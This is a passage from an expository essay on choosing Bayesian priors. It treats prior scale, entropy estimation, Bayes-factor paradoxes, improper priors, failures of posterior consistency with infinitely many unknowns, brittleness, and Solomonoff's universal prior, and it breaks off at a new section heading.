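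Carnap could reply that coin tosses are also evidence about whether the coin is fair. Glennan answers that it should take far more than four tosses to shake our confidence, and that at some ill-defined point we start to doubt our beliefs about the coin and consider a different method. But a single prior can produce this behaviour without any change of method. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.999 that the coin is fair and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over all biases. After four heads, they still give the next head a probability of about 0.50. After 20 heads, the odds are about 50 to 1 that the coin is not fair, and the next head has a probability of about 0.95. This doesn't refute Glennan's main point, though, because the figure of 0.999 came from knowing about coins.

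When repeated trials share an unknown but constant cause, it is sensible to spread belief over that cause, here the bias. Someone with good reason to favour a particular value can give it extra weight, as in the mixed prior above. Spreading belief evenly over complete histories is a bad choice for anyone who wants to learn, because it makes the past irrelevant to the future.

### Choosing a scale

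After deciding which unknown to spread belief over, we still have to choose a scale for it. Suppose an engineer knows only that a type of component has an average lifetime between 1 and 1,000 days. A flat prior over the number of days gives a probability of 9/999, or about 0.9%, that the average is below 10 days. A flat prior over the logarithm of the number of days makes that probability one third, because 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 are equal steps on that scale.

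Neither prior is flat on the other's scale. The flat prior over days puts about 90% of its probability between 100 and 1,000 days, so it strongly favors that order of magnitude. The logarithmic prior's density per day is a hundred times as high at 5 days as at 500.

The choice matters most when there is little data. Suppose the components fail at a constant rate, and one of them fails after 5 days. The engineer's probability that the average lifetime is below 10 days is then about 12% with the first prior and 61% with the second. After ten failures, after an average of 5 days each, the figures are 93% and 97%. More failures would narrow the gap further.

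The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that produces the same prior whichever scale you use for the unknown. It gives more density to regions where a small change in the unknown would change the probabilities of the data more sharply. After *m* heads in *n* tosses of a coin, the estimated chance of heads is (*m* + 1/2)/(*n* + 1) under this rule, instead of Laplace's (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). But the prior depends on the planned experiment, so two ways of measuring the same quantity can require different priors. That is awkward if the prior is meant to describe what someone believes about the quantity.

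For a positive quantity whose order of magnitude is unknown, a flat prior over the logarithm, with stated limits, is usually a better choice than a flat prior over the quantity itself. A flat prior over a component's average lifetime can imply odds of 110 to 1 against an average below 10 days, and few people who say they have no idea how long the component lasts would bet at those odds. It's a good idea to work out what a prior implies about a few concrete claims like this one before using it. If two defensible scales still lead to different decisions after the data are in, the data haven't settled the question.

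### A flat prior can be nearly certain about entropy

With many unknowns, a prior can look even on every scale someone thinks to check and still put most of its probability on a narrow range of values for a quantity calculated from them. The standard example is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. For 1,000 outcomes, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one outcome is certain, to 9.97 bits, when all are equally likely.

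A flat prior over distributions treats every list of 1,000 probabilities that adds up to one as equally likely. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, give formulas for the mean and variance of the entropy under this prior. With natural logarithms, they become

mean = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 6.485

variance = (2/1001) × (π²/6 − 1) − (1/1001² + 1/1002² + …) ≈ 0.000289

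The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.0170. Dividing by ln 2 converts both figures to bits, giving a mean of 9.36 and a standard deviation of 0.0245. So before seeing any data, someone with this prior is almost certain that the entropy lies between 9.31 and 9.41 bits. A distribution that spreads probability equally over half the outcomes has an entropy of 8.97 bits, 16 standard deviations below the mean.

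This happens because the entropy is a sum of 1,000 small contributions, one from each outcome. Under the flat prior these contributions are almost independent, so their random variations mostly cancel, just as the proportion of heads in a long series of fair coin tosses stays close to one half.

The prior can overwhelm a fairly large amount of data. Suppose that only ten of the 1,000 outcomes ever occur, each with probability 1/10, so the true entropy is 3.32 bits, and that each of the ten appears 100 times in 1,000 observations. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary observation to every outcome, so the 990 outcomes that have never occurred still get 49.5% of the predicted probability. The posterior mean of the entropy is about 7.3 bits, with a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the estimate is wrong by more than 50 standard deviations. It eventually converges to the true value, as Freedman's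 theorem implies, and after 100,000 observations in the same proportions it is 3.46 bits.

Changing the number of imaginary observations doesn't solve the problem. Priors that add the same number to every outcome are called symmetric Dirichlet priors. Nemenman and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the entropy under these priors is at most about 0.61 bits. It reaches that maximum when each of the 1,000 outcomes gets about a thousandth of an imaginary observation, and the expected entropy is then only about 1.4 bits. Choosing the number of imaginary observations therefore nearly fixes the entropy in advance.

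Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, point out that the narrow posterior intervals come from the narrow prior, not from strong evidence. A user who looked only at the reported uncertainty would not notice this. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) proves that, when there are many possible outcomes, these priors do no better in the worst case than calculating the entropy directly from the observed frequencies.

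Nemenman and colleagues instead mix the whole family of Dirichlet priors, weighted so that the expected entropy is spread roughly evenly between zero and its maximum. In their simulations with 1,000 outcomes, the error fell to about 10% after 30 observations for three quite different distributions. Repeated outcomes contain a lot of information about how concentrated a distribution is, even when there are too few observations to estimate all 1,000 probabilities.

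Someone who wants to estimate the entropy should choose a prior that is roughly even over entropy, and the same applies to any other summary of many unknowns. They can check a prior by drawing a few thousand sets of unknowns from it, calculating the summary for each, and looking at the spread. Nemenman and colleagues say there is less reason to expect the mixed prior to estimate the individual probabilities well, so someone who needs those should check the prior's implications for them too.

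### Testing whether an effect is zero

In the examples so far, more data gradually corrected the prior, and a wider prior wasn't obviously worse than a narrower one. Hypothesis tests are different, because a prior can favour one of the hypotheses simply by being too wide.

Suppose a researcher has 100 independent observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is 0.25. One hypothesis is that the true mean, which we can call the effect, is exactly zero. The other is that it isn't, in which case the researcher gives it a normal prior centred at zero with standard deviation *t*, the prior's width. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the posterior odds in favour of zero are

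√(1 + *nt*²) × exp[−(*z*²/2) × *nt*²/(1 + *nt*²)]

Here *n* is the number of observations, and *z*, the average multiplied by √*n*, is 2.5. By the usual significance test, this is fairly strong evidence against zero, with a p-value of 0.012. The table shows how the Bayesian answer depends on *t*.

| Width of the prior | Odds | Estimated effect, if it isn't zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 5.5 to 1 against zero | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
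| 1 | 2.2 to 1 against zero | 0.25 ± 0.10 |
| 10 | 4.4 to 1 for zero | 0.25 ± 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 439 to 1 for zero | 0.25 ± 0.10 |

The first row uses the width that makes the case against zero as strong as possible. The last column shows that increasing the width from 1 to 1,000 barely changes the estimate, so a researcher who has always used very wide priors for estimation may see no danger in using one for a test.

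The odds change because data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it predicted them. With a width of 1,000, the second hypothesis spreads its predictions over averages in the hundreds and thousands, and its probability density at 0.25 is only about 0.0004. The hypothesis of zero effect predicts an average within a few tenths of zero, and its density at 0.25 is about 0.175, so the ratio is 439. As the width increases without limit, the odds in favour of zero do too, whatever the data are. This is Bartlett's paradox, which he presented in a 1957 comment on a paper by Lindley.

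In Lindley's own paradox, the prior's width stays fixed and the sample size grows while *z* stays the same. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (Lovric, 2025) gives the example of a trial with 5,000 observations and a *z* of 1.96, which is just significant at the 5% level. With a prior width of about 0.7, the odds are 7.3 to 1 in favour of zero. This is reasonable because the average in such a trial is only 0.028, and someone who expected a real effect to be around 0.7 would have good reason to put so small a difference down to chance.

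For any fixed width, the posterior still converges to the truth as data grow. If the effect really is 0.25, the evidence against zero grows exponentially with the number of observations, while the penalty for width grows only with the square root of that number. If the observed average stays at 0.25, the odds turn against zero after about 70 observations with a width of 1, and after about 313 with a width of 1,000. Even with the larger width, the odds against zero are more than a billion to one by 1,000 observations. A wide prior therefore does its harm when the data are finite. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that the order of the limits matters because the test always favours zero if the width goes to infinity before the data arrive.

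*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that Bartlett's result is a paradox only for someone who thinks a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge. This seems right, because a width of 1,000 implies a 92% chance that any real effect is larger than 100 standard deviations. Almost nobody believes that, but the formula gives the correct answer for someone who does, since an average of 0.25 would then be good evidence that there was no effect.

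Lovric is more critical of the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, in these tests. For every result significant at the 5% level in this model, there is a prior width at which the conclusion reverses, so two Bayesians can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. For the 100 observations above, that width is 2.26. Heavy tails don't prevent such reversals. Lovric considers a result with a *z* of 2.0 from 50 observations, using a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior with the default width in two popular statistics programs. The odds come out almost exactly even, so a slight change in the prior's width would determine which hypothesis they favor. With infinitely many unknowns, some heavy-tailed priors even make the posterior inconsistent.

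A researcher should therefore choose the width before looking at the data, based on what is known about similar effects, and report the width at which the conclusion would reverse. If real effects in the field are rarely larger than 0.5, a reversal at 2.26 is not a concern, but a reversal at 0.4 means that the data haven't settled the question. If nobody seriously believes that the effect is exactly zero, it is better to estimate its size than to test whether it is zero, since the estimate barely depends on the width.

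### Improper priors

Someone who wants to avoid choosing a width might use a flat density over the whole number line. Statisticians call this an improper prior because its total is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. However, multiplying it by the probability of the data often gives a function with a finite total, and people rescale that function to use as a posterior. For the 100 observations above, this gives a sensible estimate of 0.25 ± 0.10.

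An improper flat prior doesn't work for testing a hypothesis that has an ordinary prior. The flat prior has no finite total to fix its height, so multiplying it by ten gives the same prior. That factor cancels out of an estimate, but it multiplies the odds against the hypothesis by ten, so the odds depend on an arbitrary choice of height.

The usual defence of improper priors is that they approximate very wide proper ones. For any fixed data set, cutting the prior off at wider and wider limits brings the posterior as close as you like to the one from the improper prior, provided that posterior has a finite total. But the approximation can still be bad on average over the data that the cut-off priors predict. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) proves that for some improper priors, no sequence of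 proper priors makes this average error shrink to zero.

One example is a puzzle that Fraser, Monette and Ng published in 1985. Someone picks a positive whole number and then reports one of three things with equal probability: double the number, double the number plus one, or half the number, rounded down (with 1 reported as half of 1). Whatever the number is, the chance that they report the half is 1/3. An observer with a flat prior over all positive whole numbers hears "50". The original number must be 25, 100 or 101, and the flat prior makes these equally likely. The report is the half if the number was 100 or 101, so the observer's credence that it is the half is 2/3. This credence is at least 2/3 for every possible report. An observer who kept betting at even odds that the report was the half would therefore lose about two bets in three.

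A proper prior can't produce this mismatch. With a flat prior over the numbers from 1 to a million, about half of all reports would be above 500,000, and the observer would know that none of those was a half. Their credence would be 2/3 about half the time and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 1/3. Raising the limit doesn't help the improper prior, because about half of all reports still fall in the range where the limit matters.

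The underlying problem is again scale. There are twice as many whole numbers with eleven binary digits as with ten, so a flat prior over whole numbers strongly favours long ones. In a simplified version of this problem, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that a flat prior over the number of digits, although also improper, is a limit of proper priors in the stricter sense. Even with such a prior, a milder mismatch between credences and frequencies can remain.

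An improper prior is a reasonable shortcut for estimating a few parameters in a standard model if proper priors with wide limits give practically the same answer wherever the limits are. If the answer depends on the limits, or if the prior belongs to only one of the hypotheses in a test, the user should choose a proper prior with limits they can defend.

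## Why covering every possibility can fail when there are infinitely many unknowns

With finitely many possible outcomes, a badly chosen wide prior slows learning, but full support ensures that the posterior eventually converges to the truth. That guarantee doesn't extend to infinitely many outcomes, even for a simple die with a face for every positive whole number. A hypothesis about such a die is an endless list of probabilities that add up to one. A prior can have the true list in its support and the posterior can still, with probability one, converge to a false list.

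### Freedman's infinite die

Freedman made this problem famous in 1963. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes his example, in which the truth was a geometric distribution, where each face's chance is a fixed fraction of the previous face's chance. The truth was in the prior's support, but the posterior converged to a different geometric distribution.

To see how this can happen in a simplified case, suppose the true chances of 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The learner favours a false hypothesis, under which the chances are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. The learner also has an endless list of alternatives. The first matches the truth except that 1 never comes up, the second matches it except that 2 never comes up, and so on, with the other chances scaled up to compensate. Alternatives far down the list are almost identical to the truth,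 because a number like 50 hardly ever comes up. The truth is therefore in the prior's support as long as every alternative has some prior probability.

Each alternative drops to probability zero when the number it excludes comes up. The surviving alternatives are those whose excluded number has not yet come up, and they fit the data better than the favourite does, by a factor of about 1.12 per roll. If the alternatives' prior probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the survivors end up with nearly all the posterior probability, and the posterior approaches the truth.

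Suppose the prior probabilities of the alternatives are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻⁶⁴ and so on, with the exponent quadrupling each time, and the favourite has the rest. After 100 rolls, the numbers 1 to 4 have almost certainly all come up, so the surviving alternatives have a combined prior probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio in their favour is something like a million, far too small to make up for that. Unlike with an ordinary die, more rolls make the problem worse, because the prior odds against the survivors grow faster than the evidence for them. Doubling the number of rolls roughly doubles the exponent of the likelihood ratio, but it also tends to eliminate one more alternative, which quadruples the exponent of the prior odds.

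Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, reports an obvious objection to Freedman's 1963 example: nobody could build such a prior without knowing the truth. Freedman answered this objection in a 1965 paper. Some priors contain only a finite number of hypotheses, one of which gives every number a positive chance while each of the others excludes at least one number. If the true die can land on every number, the data eventually rule out every hypothesis that excludes a number, and the posterior settles on the remaining one whether or not it is true. These priors don't have full support, but there is one as close as you like to any given prior. Freedman used this to prove that most full-support priors are inconsistent at most hypotheses, where "most" has the same topological sense as in Belot's argument. Typically, the posterior never settles and its weight keeps moving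 from one region to another.

Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, thought this theorem still lacked an adequate answer. Kleijn concludes more mildly that full support is the wrong condition and that a frequentist needs a stricter one. That seems right, since topological size is a poor guide to what to expect and nobody picks a prior at random from the space of all priors. Freedman also found priors that work for the infinite die. In one of them, the chance of 1 is a random fraction broken off a stick of length one, the chance of 2 is a random fraction broken off the remainder, and so on. An analyst can specify almost any opinion about the first thousand chances, complete the prior by breaking sticks, and have consistency at every hypothesis.

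### A posterior that swings between two wrong values

Bayesians tended to respond to Freedman's early examples by saying that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman therefore examined a prior that the statistician Siddhartha Dalal had proposed in 1979 for the everyday problem of estimating a quantity from repeated measurements, when the errors are symmetric around zero but the shape of their distribution is otherwise unknown. The prior for the quantity is a normal distribution, and the prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, explained below, centred on a Cauchy distribution.

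For some error shapes, this prior leads to nearly the same estimate as certainty that the errors are Cauchy. The Cauchy density at a distance *d* from its centre is proportional to 1/(1 + *d*²). Suppose the true quantity is 0 and each measurement is equally likely to be near 2 or near −2. If the quantity were 0, every measurement would have a density proportional to 1/5. If it were √3 (about 1.73), the densities would be proportional to 1/1.07 for measurements near 2 and 1/14.9 for those near −2. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, so each measurement favours 1.73 over the truth by a factor of 1.25 on average. It favours −1.73 by the same factor.

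The posterior favours whichever of the two wrong values is on the side with more measurements. Each measurement near 2 multiplies the odds in favour of 1.73 over −1.73 by about 14, and each one near −2 divides them by about 14. With 5,010 measurements on one side and 4,990 on the other, the odds are about 10²³ to 1. The majority changes sides infinitely often as data accumulate, so the posterior keeps switching from near certainty in one wrong value to near certainty in the other.

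Diaconis and Freedman smooth the two clusters into a density with three humps, the tallest at zero, and prove that the swings remain. The mean and median of the measurements converge to the truth in this case. The Bayesian estimate also converges to the truth if the error density has a single hump, but an analyst who chose this prior because the shape was unknown can't assume it does. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

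### Ignorance about how much a first guess is worth

Linero gives a simpler example, and reports having come across it in practice while reviewing someone's work. An analyst has a sample of measurements and a first guess at the distribution they come from, such as a particular normal curve. A Dirichlet process is a prior over distributions built around such a guess. Its concentration, α, is the number of imaginary observations that the guess is worth. After *N* real observations, the estimated distribution is

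α/(α + *N*) × guess + *N*/(α + *N*) × observed data

With an α of 10 and 1,000 observations, the guess gets about 1% of the weight. For any fixed α, this share shrinks to zero as the number of observations grows, and the posterior converges to the truth.

But the analyst doesn't know how much weight the guess deserves. A Bayesian would naturally put a prior on α and learn it from the data.

This goes wrong because of ties. Every distribution that a Dirichlet process generates puts all its probability on separate points, so the process predicts that exact values will recur. After *j* observations, the next one is a fresh draw from the guess with probability α/(α + *j*), and otherwise it copies an earlier one. The probability that *N* observations are all different is therefore

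α/α × α/(α + 1) × … × α/(α + *N* − 1)

The probability that 100 observations all differ is about 10⁻⁷¹ if α is 10, 0.8% if α is 1,000, and 61% if α is 10,000. Precise measurements of a continuous quantity never repeat, so they are always evidence for a larger α, which gives the guess more weight. This happens however badly the guess fits. When all the values differ, the model treats each one as a fresh draw from the guess whatever α is, so the quality of the fit cancels out when comparing values of α.

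Only the prior on α can keep α small, and whether it does depends on how fast the prior's tail falls. The table uses Linero's formulas, with a scale of 1 for each prior.

| Prior on α | Most probable α after 1,000 distinct observations | Weight on the guess | Where the posterior settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 30 | 3% | The truth |
| Exponential | 470 | 32% | 68% truth, 32% guess |
| Half-Cauchy | 250,000 | 99.6% | The guess |

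The half-Cauchy prior is the widest of the three and gives the worst result. With a sample of 1,000, the analyst would report almost exactly the curve they started with and would seem to have strong evidence for it. Widening the exponential prior also makes the result worse. If its mean is 10 instead of 1, the guess keeps 66% of the weight forever, and if its mean is 100, the guess keeps 87%. Heavy tails helped with the estimate of a company's income on a dry day, but here they prevent learning. All three priors have full support over distributions, provided the guess gives every region some probability.

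One might call this misspecification instead of inconsistency, since a prior under which ties are certain gives continuous distributions a total probability of zero. Diaconis and Freedman had answered a similar objection to their own example by noting that a Dirichlet process gives every particular distribution probability zero, so after a failure someone can always find a feature that distinguishes the distribution that caused it. Their warning about hindsight is fair, but an analyst could have noticed the ties in advance by simulating a data set from the prior.

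The analyst can repair this in several ways. One is to put an upper limit on α, which counts as a light tail. Another is to choose the α that best predicts observations left out of the fit, as Linero suggests, although this isn't Bayesian updating. A third is to use a Dirichlet process mixture, which blurs every point into a small smooth curve and so doesn't predict ties. In *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025) replace conditionalization with a rule that limits how much the prior can count against any conclusion. They prove that this rule converges for any prior, under certain conditions on the data and the measure of fit.

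### Schwartz's condition

Lorraine Schwartz showed in 1965 that none of these failures can occur if the prior has Kullback-Leibler support at the truth, the stricter kind of support that measures closeness by divergence.

If the hypotheses within a small divergence δ of the truth have a positive combined prior probability *p*, then after *n* observations the likelihood of the truth is at most about e^(δ*n*) times theirs. Their combined weight relative to the truth is therefore at least about *p* × e^(−δ*n*). A statistical test can distinguish the truth from the hypotheses that give some interval a noticeably wrong probability, with an error rate that falls exponentially as *n* grows. The weight of those hypotheses therefore falls exponentially too, at a rate that doesn't depend on δ. If δ is smaller than that rate, the hypotheses near the truth eventually far outweigh them, however small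 *p* was.

In the infinite-die example, every alternative excludes a number that does come up, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. The favourite's divergence is about 0.12, the smallest of any distribution in the prior. In Linero's example, every distribution the prior generates gives probability zero to almost all the values that the true distribution produces, so the divergence is again infinite.

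Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A Dirichlet process with a fixed α violates it, but its posterior still converges to the truth. Kleijn gives another example, in which the data come from an interval of known width and unknown position. Shifting the interval even slightly excludes some possible observations, so no prior can satisfy the condition, yet the posterior is consistent. A prior that fails the condition therefore needs its own proof of consistency.

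Schwartz's theorem establishes what statisticians call weak consistency, which means that the posterior concentrates on distributions that give nearly the right probability to every interval. *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* (2026) considers this enough for most statistical applications and decisions. It may not be enough for someone who wants to know the density itself, for example to count its peaks.

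### Barron's counterexample

In 1988 Andrew Barron constructed a prior that satisfies Schwartz's condition but leads to the wrong density. The true density is uniform between 0 and 1, so it equals 1 everywhere in that range. The prior puts half its probability on a family of smooth densities that includes the uniform one, with very little of it close to the uniform. The other half is on jagged densities. Each of these divides the range into an even number of equal intervals and equals 2 on a randomly chosen half of them and 0 on the rest. The prior includes jagged densities with smaller and smaller intervals.

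With very fine intervals, a jagged density gives nearly the right probability to any range of ordinary length, but it is wrong at every point. If all *n* observations fall where the density is 2, its likelihood is 2ⁿ times that of the uniform density. Only about one in 2ⁿ of the jagged densities fits the data this way, but there are enough of them that the average likelihood of the very fine ones stays close to that of the uniform density. The jagged half of the prior therefore keeps a weight of at least about 1/*n*. The smooth half has so little probability near the truth that its weight falls to around e^(−2√*n*) infinitely often. For 1,000 observations, that is about 10⁻²⁷, compared with roughly a thousandth for the jagged half. So the posterior keeps returning to near certainty that the density is jagged.

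Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, argue that Barron's example shouldn't worry anyone in practice. It is the only known example of its kind, and they show that Barron's prior is consistent at every density in the model except the uniform one, which the jagged densities target. They also prove that any similar failure needs a prior whose probabilities very precisely match the likelihood ratios between its hypotheses and the truth, which a modeller could arrange only by already knowing the truth. The proof covers only models, including Barron's, in which the posterior concentrates on hypotheses whose average likelihood ratio per observation stays below some fixed limit.

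The risk is smaller still in models with a few parameters. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, show that Bayesian updating can fail to reach the truth in these models only if they contain densities that oscillate ever faster around exactly the true distribution. An ordinary model could contain such densities for at most a few isolated true distributions. Models with infinitely many unknowns are flexible enough to contain them for almost any true distribution, so failure is possible, but only if the prior puts enough weight on those densities.

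These results don't conflict with Linero's experience as a reviewer, because they assume Schwartz's condition and his example violates it. Together, the results and the example suggest that an analyst whose prior meets the condition need not worry much about inconsistency, but that it is quite easy to break the condition by accident. In Linero's example, the analyst broke it by adding a single extra prior out of modesty.

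### Bayesian brittleness

Two priors might also be practically indistinguishable but lead to opposite conclusions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that this can happen whenever observations come from a continuous range and are precise enough. They measure the difference between two distributions by the largest gap in the probabilities they give to any event. For any nonzero gap and any amount of data, some change to the model within that gap moves the posterior estimate of any chosen quantity to practically any value the original model allowed.

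In their simplest example, an analyst wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation, at 0.5. The prior is even over a family of densities, some leaning towards 0 and some towards 1, and the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The example then changes every density except the 0.1% that lean most strongly towards 1, dividing its height by a billion in a very narrow notch around 0.5. The notch can be narrow enough to make almost no difference to the probability of any event. But the observation falls inside the notch, so it now counts strongly against nearly all the densities, and the estimate jumps to almost 1.

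Wallstrom and Higdon (2013) reply in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* that nobody could write this model down before seeing the data, because they wouldn't know where to put the notch, and that nobody would believe it afterwards. In their example, four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 give an estimate of 0.26. Putting notches at those four points can push the estimate close to 1, because the only hypotheses left are ones under which four values that low have a probability of about 10⁻³⁸.

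Owhadi and colleagues answer that looking for the worst prior in a set always means looking for one that suits the data, so the objection would dismiss the practice of testing conclusions against a set of priors. They also argue that learning is impossible without sensitivity. Suppose a claim has even prior odds, and the hypotheses may differ in the probability they give the data by a factor of up to α² (this α is unrelated to Linero's). If α is 1, we can learn nothing from the data. By Bayes' rule, if α is 2, the likelihood ratio can reach 4 and the posterior probability 0.8. If α is 10, they can reach 100 and 0.99. The allowed difference compounds when it applies to each observation separately. Leaving the probability of each observation uncertain by 1% in either direction allows a likelihood ratio of about 21,000 after 500 observations.

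Wallstrom and Higdon have the stronger argument about notches, because a prior that someone could choose only after seeing the data isn't a serious alternative to the one they actually used. But their reply doesn't answer the point about compounding, since small errors in a model can add up in the same direction without anyone arranging it.

Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, accept that the worst priors in the original results depend on the data, but they describe another kind of fragility that does not. For example, the learner in the earlier coin examples who is almost sure that the coin is fair differs from the one who is completely sure by only a millionth of their credence, but only the first can ever find the true bias. In a discussion of their article, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that Bayesians can avoid priors that exclude serious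 contenders. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this works if the range of hypotheses is bounded and includes the truth. If the range is unbounded, every prior gives some regions so little probability that a tiny change could remove it all, and if the model excludes the truth, even a smooth and sensible prior can be fragile.

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves under mild assumptions that, for a fixed set of data, a small enough change in the prior changes the posterior by at most a constant times the size of that change. However, the constant grows as the posterior concentrates, so a very confident posterior can be more sensitive to the prior than a vague one.

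### Checks for a prior with infinitely many unknowns

*Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2026) advises examining different classes of these problems separately, because no single theorem covers them all. Someone planning to use such a prior can do the following.

1. Look for a consistency theorem that covers the whole prior, including any priors on its settings. A theorem for a fixed α doesn't cover a prior on α.
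2. Check Schwartz's condition. If every hypothesis the prior can generate gives probability zero to something that could happen, the condition fails.
3. Simulate a few data sets from the prior and compare them with real data. Look for features such as ties that appear in one and not the other.
4. Try what Diaconis and Freedman call the "what if" method. Invent a truth, generate data from it, and see whether the posterior approaches it as the sample grows from 100 to 10,000. Include truths that are far from the first guess or have several humps.
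5. Run a simple non-Bayesian estimate on the same simulated data, such as the median or the observed frequencies. If it finds the truth and the posterior doesn't, change the prior.
6. Before seeing the real data, write down a few other priors that would have been just as reasonable, with different tails as well as different widths, and report the conclusion under each.

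## Giving some probability to every computable hypothesis

In each failure of consistency above, the prior gave the true hypothesis a probability of zero, whatever probability it gave to nearby hypotheses. When all the hypotheses can be put in a single list, a prior can avoid this by giving each one a positive probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious prior of this kind in 1964. It covers every hypothesis whose predictions a computer could calculate, which includes all physical theories, according to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007).

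### How the prior works

Suppose the data arrive as a sequence of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of the next bit after any finite run of earlier bits. It is computable if some program can calculate those probabilities to any desired accuracy. Its complexity, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest such program in a chosen programming language. Solomonoff's prior gives the hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

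For the weights to add up to at most one, no program in the language can be the beginning of another. If you write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit and stopping as soon as the program is complete, the chance of writing a particular program of *K* bits is 2^(−*K*). Each sequence of tosses produces at most one program, so these chances add up to at most one.

A second version of the prior assigns the data the probability that a computer's output begins with them when its program is an endless sequence of coin tosses. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

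Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present the prior as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, which favors simple theories. They also argue that the prior largely avoids the problem of choosing a scale. A short program can convert a lifetime in days into its logarithm, so restating a hypothesis in terms of the logarithm changes its complexity by only a few bits.

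Under this prior, evidence can also confirm general laws, as Hutter points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). The prior gives "all ravens are black" a positive probability, which evidence can raise, whereas a flat prior on the proportion of ravens that are black gives it zero.

### Dominance and the error bound

The probability that the prior gives to a string of data is a weighted sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to it. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. If *M* is the prior's probability for the data and *μ* is the probability under some computable hypothesis of complexity *K*, then

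*M* ≥ 2^(−*K*) × *μ*

This property is called dominance, and the prior's main guarantees follow from it.

Suppose first that the true hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, so *μ* is always 1. Then *M* never falls below 2^(−*K*), however long the sequence is. *M* is the product of the probabilities that the prior gave to each bit in turn. Each time the prior gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most *K* times.

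When the data are partly random, the fair comparison is with someone who knows the true probabilities. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

ln(*μ*/*M*) ≤ *K* × ln 2

The average of the left side, if the hypothesis is true, is the sum over all steps of the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for the next bit. A standard inequality makes each of these divergences at least twice the squared error in the probability of a 1. Therefore

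total expected squared error ≤ *K* × (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35*K*

Solomonoff published this result in 1978. Chernov and colleagues add up the errors for both symbols, so their limit is twice as large. If the true hypothesis is computable, the total is finite, so the errors shrink towards zero with probability one. The guarantee covers someone who only watches the data arrive, not an agent whose choices affect what it sees.

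For a hypothesis with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. A coin-flip guess about a fully predictable bit has a squared error of 1/4, so this limit alone would allow nearly 1,400 such guesses. The halving argument gives a tighter limit of 1,000 for predictable sequences.

### What the bound means after 50 observations

A limit of 1,000 coin-flip guesses doesn't help someone with only 50 observations, because all 50 predictions could be coin-flip guesses. If the true hypothesis had a complexity of only 20 bits, the limit would be 20, so at least 30 of the 50 predictions would have to favour the correct bit.

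The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why complex hypotheses need so much data. Suppose "the bits are tosses of a fair coin" has a complexity of 20 bits, and a rival that predicts every bit has a complexity of 1,000. The prior odds against the rival are 2⁹⁸⁰ to 1. Fifty correct predictions multiply the odds in its favour by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, but the odds against it are still roughly 10²⁸⁰ to 1. Each bit of data can offset at most one bit of the rival's extra complexity relative to the fair coin.

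The bound limits the total error but doesn't determine how large the error will be or when it will occur. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a sequence in which every symbol is the same complicated picture, 512 pixels square and in 16.8 million colours. Describing the picture can take about 6.3 million bits, so the standard bound allows millions of errors. Yet after one picture, the prior already gives a high probability to the same one appearing again, and the total number of errors is at most a small constant that doesn't depend on the picture. In the opposite case, a program prints a million 0s and then starts a complicated pattern. Predictions from the prior would be very good for a million steps and bad after that.

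For a simple model, such as a coin with an unknown bias, the typical error after *n* observations is around 1/√*n*. Chernov and colleagues note that because Solomonoff's prior is universal, we can't make useful statements of this kind about its error at any particular moment.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend the universal prior, but they still advise choosing the smallest set of hypotheses that contains the truth, because every unnecessary hypothesis takes weight from the others. With ten equally weighted hypotheses, the limit on the total squared error is (ln 10)/2, or about 1.15, instead of 347.

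### The choice of programming language

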